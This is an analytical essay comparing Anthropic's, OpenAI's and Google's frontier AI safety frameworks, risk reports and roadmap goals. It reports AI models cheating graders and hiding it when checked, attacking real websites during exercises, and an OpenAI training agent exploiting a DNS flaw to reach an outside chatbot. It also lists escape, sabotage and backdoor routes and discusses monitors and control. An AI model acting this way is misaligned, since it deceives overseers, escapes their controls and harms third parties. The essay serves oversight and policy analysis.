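In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic made the kind of argument its policy calls for. The report covered events up to July 15, when Anthropic's most capable models were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat stronger model used only internally.

The definition of misalignment includes any computation that could influence a model's output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's public statement of how Claude should behave). It covers computations that nobody can observe, but not honest mistakes or sloppy code.

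Anthropic then considers eight routes to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general, or sabotage particular pieces of it. It could hide backdoors in code to help later models, or poison their training data. It could escape with its weights, or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. It could also undermine research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government.

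The next step is to divide misalignment into the forms Anthropic already knows about and the forms it doesn't. It divides the unknown forms again. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each type,

risk = chance that it exists × harm it would do × share of that harm nobody prevents.

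Anthropic supports its estimates with eight claims.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose | In tests, they are poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The known cases look like overeager attempts to do the task, and none appears to be part of a hidden plan |
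| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models with similar training showed none. Models that Anthropic made misaligned on purpose were easy to spot |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the same evidence, and the number of steps a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably need many attempts, monitors would probably see at least one, and staff would then respond |
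| Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Little direct evidence. Anthropic relies more on such misalignment being unlikely |
| The eight routes cover the important dangers | Staff tried to think of others |
| The risk that somebody makes a model misaligned on purpose is low | A hidden flaw would be hard to insert unnoticed, and few people would have a motive |

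Anthropic thought these claims probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because of its uncertainty and recent cybersecurity incidents. In April, it had rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

The argument depends on the claim about covert capabilities. Most of the other evidence consists of searches that found nothing, which is informative only if the models couldn't have hidden what evaluators were looking for. Anthropic lists among its concerns that it may have misjudged covert capabilities, and accepts that many of the other claims would then fail too.

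Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a dangerous form of misalignment exists, and that Anthropic would fail to prevent a tenth of the harm. Multiplying these gives

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose the models are good at hiding things. Clean tests are then much weaker evidence, so the chance might be 10 percent, and monitoring is less useful, so 80 percent of the harm might get through:

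0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The risk is 80 times higher, because one mistake has spoiled two estimates that looked independent.

Anthropic states several other limitations. Models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow. A model that quietly holds back effort on safety research would be hard to catch. When the report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 during UK AISI tests. The Hugging Face hack had also made Anthropic less sure that serious misalignment would arise only if someone trained for it.

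### Objections to the argument

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the newsletter writer Mowshowitz accepts that current models probably lack strong covert capabilities. But he notes that most of the evidence comes from tests, and a model with such capabilities might have recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic's tools for reading models' internal states give him some reassurance.

He is more critical of the idea that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. On 141,006 occasions during an evaluation, its models had unintended open internet access, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic didn't find out until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This is strong evidence against the claim that staff would notice problems, since the models weren't trying to hide. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would miss deliberate sabotage, because its monitors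 look for that specifically.

Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic can't treat its success against the eight routes it prepared for as evidence about a ninth it never considered. He doubts the claim that Anthropic might prevent harm from pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about, because a company that had failed to detect the misalignment would be unlikely to have prevented the harm. He had expected stronger arguments, so he came away less confident than before and would be inclined to call the risk "medium". Neither he nor Anthropic defines these risk levels precisely, so part of the disagreement is about labels.

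A writer at Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, questioned the April version of the argument. Anthropic had concluded that its assessment would probably have caught Mythos Preview if the model had been consistently pursuing aims of its own. The writer thinks current assessments are not critical, because a model at that level seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the results. If that is right, "low" may be the correct rating, but mostly because the models' abilities are limited, which will stop being true as they improve.

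### Whether this is the missing diagnosis

Anthropic's framework does contain a diagnosis in one respect, because it recognizes that its whole case depends on whether a model can deceive its overseers without leaving traces. Anyone who accepts this will want to measure covert capabilities first and avoid any training that teaches a model to tidy up its written reasoning, since that reasoning is the main evidence.

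Anthropic has acted on some of this. It held a formal review before using Model 2 internally, and first limited its use to places where it had better controls. But Mowshowitz discusses a disclosure that training had exposed models' written reasoning to quite a lot of grading pressure. Grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would weaken the evidence for the claim on which all the others depend.

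The bigger shortcoming is that the Risk Report argues that current models are safe enough but doesn't give a plan for models that aren't. Anthropic doesn't say what it will do when it can no longer claim that covert capabilities are weak. For example, it says that it should be possible to prevent harm from backdoors in code, and that it would invest the resources if required. Mowshowitz asks when that investment would be required, and wants an if-then commitment.

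Google sets a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which is roughly the ability on which Anthropic's argument depends, and reaching it triggers regular risk assessments. But Google doesn't explain why that ability would undermine its other evidence. Anthropic explains this but sets no threshold. If either company combined the two, it would have a diagnosis and a policy based on it. Once a model could deceive its overseers, the company would stop counting the model's good behavior as evidence and rely on controls that work even if the model is hostile.

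Anthropic's April report stops well short of claiming a solution. A sentence in the first version seemed to suggest that the company saw an achievable path to keeping risks low in general. After a critic objected, Anthropic narrowed the sentence, explaining that it had meant a path to fixing the specific failures it had found in Mythos Preview, not necessarily all future ones.

### Does good behavior carry over?

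A model could learn to behave well in the situations its developers trained it on but not in others, so concealment may not be the main difficulty. The research from 2026 is mixed on how often good behavior fails to carry over in this way.

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), which used older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior almost to zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. The lesson carried over even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases much like those in the test improved a model's score but not its behavior in separate audits, so a company that did this by accident could easily think it had fixed the problem.

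A model can also behave badly only in particular settings. In an experiment that Anthropic included in the Risk Report, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by cheating. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model cheated more often when it could see that it was being graded, and often tried to hide the cheating if told that somebody would check. It cheated much less when told that the test was about cheating, and it still looked fairly well aligned in settings with no grader. The cheating didn't turn into general malice, which is good news, but an auditor who tested the model only in settings without a grader would have passed it.

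Real incidents show the same unevenness. Anthropic investigated cases in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make this plainer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned but narrow, because the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been set. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but whatever caution they had learned didn't prevent the attacks in this setting.

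In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where one kind of training carried over well and another badly, but a developer can't yet count on getting the kind that carries over well.

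Poor generalization would be a better diagnosis than anything on alignment in the three frameworks. It is an identifiable difficulty, and the May experiments suggest it arises partly because training on cases close to a test may teach a model little beyond the test. It also favors particular responses, such as teaching models the reasons behind good behavior and auditing them in settings unlike their training. If the main difficulty is that models deliberately conceal things, those audits will help much less, and companies should spend the money on reading models' internal states and limiting what models can do. A company can work on both difficulties, but it should say which it thinks is the main one.

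### The retired alignment goal

Anthropic's policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Anthropic retired the roadmap's goal for alignment, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", on October 19, 2026.

The company had done most of what it set out to do. It had kept the constitution public and up to date, and its automated alignment assessment measured how well each model followed it. All its recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) included evidence from models' internal workings. It had also tested its alignment arguments on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to see whether their methods find it), but less extensively than it had intended.

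Anthropic checked a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against the constitution, and found no problems that its existing reviews weren't already catching. It stopped doing this check routinely, and a recent repeat again flagged nothing. The training data may be fine, but if good behavior often fails to carry over beyond training, a model could learn the wrong lesson from data that looks acceptable, and checking the data wouldn't reveal the problem.

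Anthropic said it retired the goal because it wanted more time to reflect on "which goals are most effective for alignment", and it promised to publish more of its thinking. Rumelt would probably approve of dropping a goal that wasn't helping. Most of the goal consisted of activities, such as publishing a document and running an assessment, and Anthropic could complete them all without learning whether its models were aligned. Anthropic didn't know what to replace the goal with, as one would expect of a company that hasn't settled on a diagnosis.

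Of the Roadmap's four areas (security, safeguards, alignment and policy), only alignment now lacks a dated goal of its own. A goal to monitor all of Anthropic's internal AI development by January 2027 should help catch misbehaving models, but it won't make them behave better. The only remaining alignment commitment is to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Anthropic still expects to be doing systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate its research, which it had thought could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027. The timing is awkward because Anthropic announced that it had met its automated research threshold on November 10, three weeks after retiring the dated alignment goal.

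## What the frameworks commit a company to do

A company can commit to ruling out some options without having decided what its main difficulty is. Suppose it has finished a model that could help the biology graduate make a known weapon. The filters need two more months of work, and a rival is about to launch a similar model. Under the current rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company would normally have to wait until the filters were ready. The rules differ much more in what they require for stronger models and in who decides whether the filters are ready.

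### Anthropic's promise in three versions

In September 2023, in version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had turned this promise into a procedure. It could deploy a model only if the model was clearly short of every threshold, or if the model had crossed one and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 protections in place and checked that nothing stronger was needed.

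The procedure also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This ruled out the natural argument that the company may as well release a model with lighter safeguards when the evidence is unclear.

Some commitments in Version 2.2 were also vague or incomplete. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", but it didn't define those levels. It hadn't worked out most of the ASL-4 protections that more dangerous models would need, and promised only to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

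Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) uses a two-column table to separate the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Version 3.4 has the same layout, and comparing it with version 2.2 shows where each of the earlier requirements went. The thresholds in versions 2.2 and 3.4 are similar but not identical.

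| Ability | Version 2.2: Anthropic's requirements for itself | Version 3.4: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.4: its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known weapons | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft | ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
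| Helping well-resourced teams make new or better weapons | Probably ASL-4 protections, with details to follow | ASL-3 protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers | Filters that well-staffed attackers can't reliably beat, and probably security against theft by states |
| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least security against theft by states, and probably a case that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable | Ambitious security research, monitoring of internal AI development, alignment audits, better attacks on its own safeguards, and Risk Reports | A strong argument that no user, employee or AI system will cause a catastrophe |

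The new policy doesn't loosen the safeguards against the biology graduate. For automated research, though, it moves security against states from Anthropic's requirements to its recommendations, and Anthropic itself now plans to research how such security might be achieved. Anthropic may not have been able to meet the old requirement, but it never had to, because it didn't find that any model had reached the automated research threshold while version 2.2 was in force.

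Anthropic's remaining firm commitments are mostly about disclosure. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It will also publish a risk analysis of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed publicly. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it will publish an analysis of that model within 30 days. It won't use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. It will keep using safeguards as described in its Risk Reports or report any changes. It could therefore weaken a safeguard and still comply by reporting the change, although it also says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

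This is a real guiding policy, and it follows from the diagnosis that one company can't make the industry safe alone. A company that believes this will focus on explaining its reasoning and persuading others. But the policy limits what a company can keep secret much more than what it can release.

### The rules at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) keeps more of the original if-then structure. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. The required security practices include multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock on-call staff and regular outside audits. By contrast, the list of safeguards against misuse is only illustrative, and OpenAI warns readers not to treat it as a checklist.

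OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified a standard for the safeguards. It also requires a Critical model to have those safeguards in place during development, so it must both write the standard and meet it before resuming training.

That is the clearest rule about stopping in the three current frameworks, because it forbids a company from continuing to train what may be its most valuable model. Its weakness is that the standard was missing. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

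Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets different rules for different risks. For misuse, Google must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing a model outside the company, but its staff can use the model in the meantime. For automated research, Google must also reduce the risk to an acceptable level before any high-risk internal use. In both cases, further development depends only on how well Google protects the weights.

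Even that condition has an unusual exception. If Google decides that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks, it could publish them and still comply with the rule about guarding them. This exception makes sense for a fairly harmless model, but Google also applies it to a model that can automate Google's own research teams.

In 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause or take extra steps if safeguards weren't ready. The rules for accepting risk in version 3.1 of its framework contain no instruction to pause development, but they do forbid a public release until someone has approved the remaining risk.

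### Who decides, and who can change the rules

| Company | Who makes the decision | Who can overrule it | Who can change the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named for ordinary decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if a comparison with rivals plays a major role | The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust |
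| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or designate decides |
| Google | "The appropriate governance function" | Unnamed, though Google says it has escalation procedures | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes |

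OpenAI's advisory group has little independence. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without it, so the group can't "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. The board committee is a stronger check because it can reverse a decision or order a different one, but only if it learns of a problem and is willing to confront the chief executive.

At Anthropic, the board has to approve new rules but not ordinary releases. The board and the Trust receive each Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The officer has an awkward mix of duties: approving decisions about models, interpreting the policy, seeing that it has enough resources and receiving complaints that somebody has broken it. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving staff at least one other executive to complain to, and a board member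 if the complaint is about the officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Board approval hasn't made Anthropic's policy hard to change. The board has approved five editions in 2026, and Anthropic only has to publish a new one by the day it takes effect. Some of the changes strengthened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped giving the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead.

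Google says that it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", but doesn't say who holds them, which makes the claim hard to assess. If Google released a dangerous model, an outsider couldn't tell from the framework who had made the mistake.

### Sorting the verbs

A reader can learn a lot about a commitment from its verbs. The company from the start of this section has already concluded that its model could help the biology graduate, and each framework has a passage on the safeguards such a model needs. In the table, a binding verb describes something the company must do, a conditional one depends on a further event or judgment, and an aspirational one expresses a hope or an intention to try.

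| Company | Binding | Conditional | Aspirational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "will maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections; "will publish updates" | None | "expect to continuously meet" the industry recommendation |
| OpenAI | "must have safeguards" before deployment | "will validate" reports that safeguards are failing, and review them, if the evidence is reasonable | "will strive to recommend" actions that disrupt as little as possible; "expect to continuously improve" |
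| Google | releases "take place only after" approval | "will deem" the safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that the added risk is acceptable | None |

All three companies use at least one binding verb, so these passages are more than aspirations. But OpenAI and Google judge for themselves whether they have met their requirements. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, which in practice means as much as its leadership thinks necessary. Google must wait for approval, but its own reviewers decide what is acceptable.

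Anthropic's commitment is firmer. Its ASL-3 protections include filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it has already built. A later filter that was easier to defeat would break this commitment, whatever Anthropic thought of the risk.

The table's wording can also make Anthropic seem to promise more than it does. In the row on automated research, Anthropic says it "will" complete its security projects and monitor all its critical AI development. But according to a footnote, this column only summarizes commitments from elsewhere in the policy and related documents. Those projects come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic describes as goals and not hard commitments.

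### Two attempts to grade the texts

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has done this kind of reading on a much larger scale. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0 percent if the company doesn't mention the subject, 50 percent for a moderately developed approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed all the scores.

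| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing practice combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The bottom row uses the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A company could therefore score three times the median by copying what its competitors already promise. Governance has the most room for improvement, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries without any new science. For example, only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and OpenAI scored 90 percent for its advisory group.

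No company scored above 50 percent on promises to halt development when safeguards fall short. None scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable target for safeguards on a released model, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

The ranking is less solid than the individual findings. The four areas count equally, and Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of its governance score. Averaging the other three areas would put OpenAI ahead, by about 33 percent to 29. The Emirati company G42 came third, with 24 percent, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. They also warn that they scored whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could earn points for a threshold set far too high.

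SaferAI revised the study in 2026 but still graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and it scored Google's framework before version 3.1 appeared. The top score therefore went to the last edition in which Anthropic did not give competition as the reason for the policy's design. Anthropic's version 3.4 contains more of a diagnosis, but it could easily score lower on halting development because Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause.

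This is expected, because the scores measure how closely a framework resembles good risk management elsewhere, and none of the four areas covers why safety is hard to achieve. Northgate, the imaginary company with a diagnosis, would score badly because it has no stated risk tolerance, audit or board committee. A company could add all three and raise its score considerably without learning anything about its main difficulty.

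*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method and examines only OpenAI's text. It applies affordance theory, which describes what an object lets people do or prevents them from doing. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, and a locked gate refuses entry. The researchers asked whether each passage requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action by the chief executive, the advisory group or the board committee.

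An analysis of OpenAI's framework concluded that it requests some evaluations but requires none, encourages the release of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. OpenAI prioritized testing in only three of the 24 categories in an MIT catalog of AI risks.

The finding about the chief executive is the most useful, because it follows directly from the rules on who decides. Some of the other findings are weaker. The 24 categories include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which OpenAI never meant to cover in a document about mass casualties and enormous economic damage. The case for "encourages" is based largely on OpenAI's decision to drop the unused Medium label, so "allows" would be fairer. The researchers also say that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, but their source is a 2024 announcement.

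Coggins and colleagues give several reasons for finding that OpenAI's framework makes no demands, including that the chief executive controls who does the testing and what resources they have, and that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The PDF point applies to every company policy, however strict. It shows that OpenAI's promises need someone to enforce them, but not how strong those promises are.

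### When a company judges its own argument

For its higher thresholds, Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe instead of listing required protections. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this leaves very little that could bind the company because, as he writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "They decide what is a good argument." A company that badly wants to release a model can always find an argument that it finds convincing. The old safety levels were valuable to outsiders because they committed Anthropic to particular protections before it knew how expensive they would be. If Anthropic failed to provide them, it would at least have to admit that.

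He calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry recommendation for known weapons, so he infers that where it doesn't say this, it probably doesn't expect to. Version 3.4 still contains no such statement about new weapons or automated research.

Parts of the criticism are too strong or out of date. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant deployment decisions, so Mowshowitz goes too far when he says that no gate stands between a finished model and its release. Anthropic has, however, published no fixed test for that approval. In May, Anthropic also revised the threshold for new weapons, which he criticized as extremely high because it required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The threshold now covers weapons whose effects could be comparable to the pandemic's.

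The usual reply is that an honest conditional policy is better than a promise the company will break, because people may rely on that promise when they take a job at Anthropic or tell a legislator that the industry can regulate itself. Mowshowitz's own complaint that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on gives this reply some support.

But a promise can change what a company does even if the company would abandon it under extreme pressure. The burden-of-proof rule is the best example, because it led to the stronger safeguards of May 2025. A policy that required only a strong argument might have produced the same decision, but it would have made it easier to argue for delaying the expense.

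The reply also justifies making the promises in version 3.4 depend on what rivals do, but not leaving their content vague, because a conditional promise can still be precise. Anthropic could say, for example, that it will not release a model that can design new pathogens until an outside team has tried for 1,000 hours to defeat the filters and failed, unless a rival has already released a comparable model. That promise would acknowledge competition, and anyone could tell whether Anthropic had kept it.

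Outside review would also help, and Anthropic has made a limited commitment to it. It must get an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers see almost everything and publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that giving a government that power is also dangerous, because officials with an arbitrary veto over new models could use it to pressure a company for unrelated reasons. He doesn't claim to have solved this, but he wants the requirements to be more concrete until someone finds a judge people can trust. Anthropic's protections against the biology graduate are nearly as concrete as he wants, but its rules for automated research, where the company expects the risks to grow fastest, are not.

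## Whether the policies lead to concrete actions

A rule's vagueness matters less if the company is visibly doing the work the rule requires. That work should consist of what Rumelt calls coherent actions, which follow from the diagnosis and support one another.

Suppose a company worries that the biology graduate will get past its filters, so it hires people to attack the filters. Hiring them is an action, and it becomes a coherent one if somebody is in charge, has a budget and a deadline, and reports each successful attack to a team that repairs the filters.

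### Anthropic's Roadmap, goal by goal

Of the three companies' publications, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes closest to a list of such actions. Anthropic hopes that public dates will be a "forcing function" that makes its departments work together. It logs its changes to the Roadmap, including the correction of a mistyped date. The table draws on that log and on *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old wording, and counts each security project as a separate goal.

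| Goal | Original aim | Target date | Outcome by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security research | Choose and begin one to three ambitious projects | April 1, 2026 | Met by April 2 |
| Data retention | Write an internal report on how keeping customer data differently could improve safeguards | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29, with no follow-up goal |
| Mock secure research environment | List what Anthropic would need to work under extreme security, and estimate costs and timelines | May 15, 2026 | Postponed to September 30, then mostly met |
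| Provable inference | Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights | September 30, 2026 | Met, and renamed "inference verification" |
| Roadmap for policymakers | Publish ambitious proposals for managing risk across the industry | July 1, 2026 | Met, then replaced by the two policy goals below |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Check training data and models against the constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19 |
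| Internal red-teaming | Find jailbreaks better than all the bug bounty participants together | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Automated attack investigations | Investigate misuse with little or no human involvement | January 1, 2027 | Pending |
| "Eyes on everything" | Record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for threats | January 1, 2027 | Pending |
| Leveling up across the board | Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Pending, and widened in October |
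| Proposal on embedded evaluators | Explain how governments can support deeper access for outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Pending |
| Framework on the pace of AI | Give policymakers options for controlling the speed of development | January 15, 2027 | Pending |

Seven of the twelve goals have an outcome. Anthropic met five, mostly met one and retired one, which is a good record. But some of the goals it met were easy, because they only required choosing a project or writing a document.

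The data retention goal in Anthropic's Roadmap is an example. Anthropic promises many customers that it will keep none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Staff finished the report on this problem three days early. Anthropic then decided not to set a new goal. It said that it was starting a major project on data retention for certain future models and that its internal processes would provide enough pressure. That may well be true, but outsiders no longer have a date to check, and Anthropic created the Roadmap because it thought public dates were useful.

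Anthropic had a better reason for postponing the mock secure research environment. The project was meant to show what its work would be like, and how much slower, on networks cut off from the outside world. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved the resources to its long list of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, when powerful AI might arrive. A system is only as secure as its weakest point, so fixing ordinary weaknesses first is sensible.

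By October, Anthropic had built a prototype, tested how much isolation slowed its work, and begun putting some of the controls into production. It had done little on physical security, although the goal mentioned it. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", so it seems less doubtful about isolation than it was in May.

The other security project deals with an attacker who secretly alters a model after training. Its prototype checks that an output came from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic (the text fragments that models read and write), and this has already caught one harmless glitch.

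The public Roadmap doesn't name an owner or a budget for any of these goals. Anthropic removes some details to protect its secrets and avoid helping attackers. Its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the full version, so they may know more. After the postponement, outsiders could see the new date, but not how many people had moved to other work or whether enough remained to meet it. They would have known if the Roadmap had included minimum staffing, which Williams and Freund suggested.

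### The red-teaming result

Anthropic's bug bounty program already paid outsiders who found ways past its biological weapons filters. In February, the company set out to build an internal method for red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses) that would be at least as good as the program's hundreds of participants combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11. The test used eight questions that the filters should block and three generations of filters, which makes

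8 × 3 = 24

question-classifier pairs. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24, winning 23 and tying one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

This is the most convincing result on the Roadmap, because Anthropic chose in advance a demanding comparison that it could have failed. However, Anthropic judged the result itself and has yet to publish the detailed account it promises, including how it scored the attacks. Each question also appears three times, so the 24 pairs are not independent tests. And hundreds of people might find a wider variety of attacks, even if none finds a better one, which would help whoever repairs the filters.

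The result is also bad news about the filters, because if Anthropic's system can equal the best human attacks in a day or two, a well-funded attacker might be able to build something similar, though the biology graduate probably couldn't. Anthropic presumably uses what the system finds to improve the filters, but it removed the goal from the Roadmap without adding one for how long the filters should withstand the new system. Such a goal would have been a measurable target for safeguards, which SaferAI found almost entirely missing from the frameworks it graded.

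### Which difficulties the goals address

| Difficulty | Goals that address it |
|---|---|
| Competition between developers | The roadmap for policymakers and the two policy proposals that replaced it |
| Misuse | Red-teaming, automated investigations, data retention |
| Theft and tampering | The list of security improvements, the mock secure environment, inference verification, "eyes on everything" |
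| Misaligned models | "Eyes on everything", in part. The retired alignment goal also addressed it |
| Unreliable measurement | None |

Anthropic's goals on misuse support one another well. Red-teaming finds tricks that attackers might use, and automated investigations look for people using them across many accounts. The investigations need records, which Anthropic doesn't keep for some customers, but the data retention project could narrow this gap. The investigations will begin with cyberattacks, so the Roadmap goes further here than Anthropic's policy, which has no threshold for them.

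The security goals also support each other. "Eyes on everything" depends on trustworthy records, and both better security and signed outputs make records harder to fake. But Anthropic plans to have AI read the records, and a deceptive model might overlook another model's misbehavior.

Only the policy goals address competition. The first led to a document calling for governments to have the power to block risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported on June 10 in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The January goal fits Anthropic's diagnosis even more closely, because no company can slow the whole industry alone.

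But Anthropic can meet each of these goals by publishing a document, whether or not any government acts on it. It can meet the January goal by publishing an explanation of why it decided not to make a proposal. The December document, due on December 15, is supposed to cover how evaluators are funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence. It does not seem to have appeared by December 5.

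A stronger goal would be to persuade two rivals to accept the same evaluators by a set date. Anthropic wouldn't fully control the outcome, but success would change the competition. Anthropic has already had some success of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let evaluators work inside OpenAI in response to a similar promise from Anthropic.

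Anthropic also has no goal for learning more about its competitors, although its promises to delay depend on clear evidence about them. It has no goal for improving measurement either, despite writing that the science of evaluation was immature. It could, for example, promise to find out by June how much its models' awareness of tests changes their behavior.

The remaining goals are also awkwardly timed. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its automated research threshold, the monitoring goal was due in seven weeks and the main security goal in nearly eight months.

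### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI's closest counterpart to the Roadmap is *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. It covers a model's progress from research to staff use to public release, and OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move. A detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how the safeguards change from stage to stage.

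During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment methods can yet prevent harm on their own. It trains its frontier models without internet access, behind three layers of barriers, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then depends more on alignment tests, filters and monitoring. After a public release, it also investigates suspicious users across several accounts.

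These actions follow from a stated difficulty more clearly than any in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can't show that a model in training is aligned, so it limits what the model can access.

On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

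The isolation failed and the monitoring worked, but the response was slow. OpenAI now has a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This does little if people take hours to give the order, so the safeguard that automatically stops the work when a model reaches the internet is probably more important.

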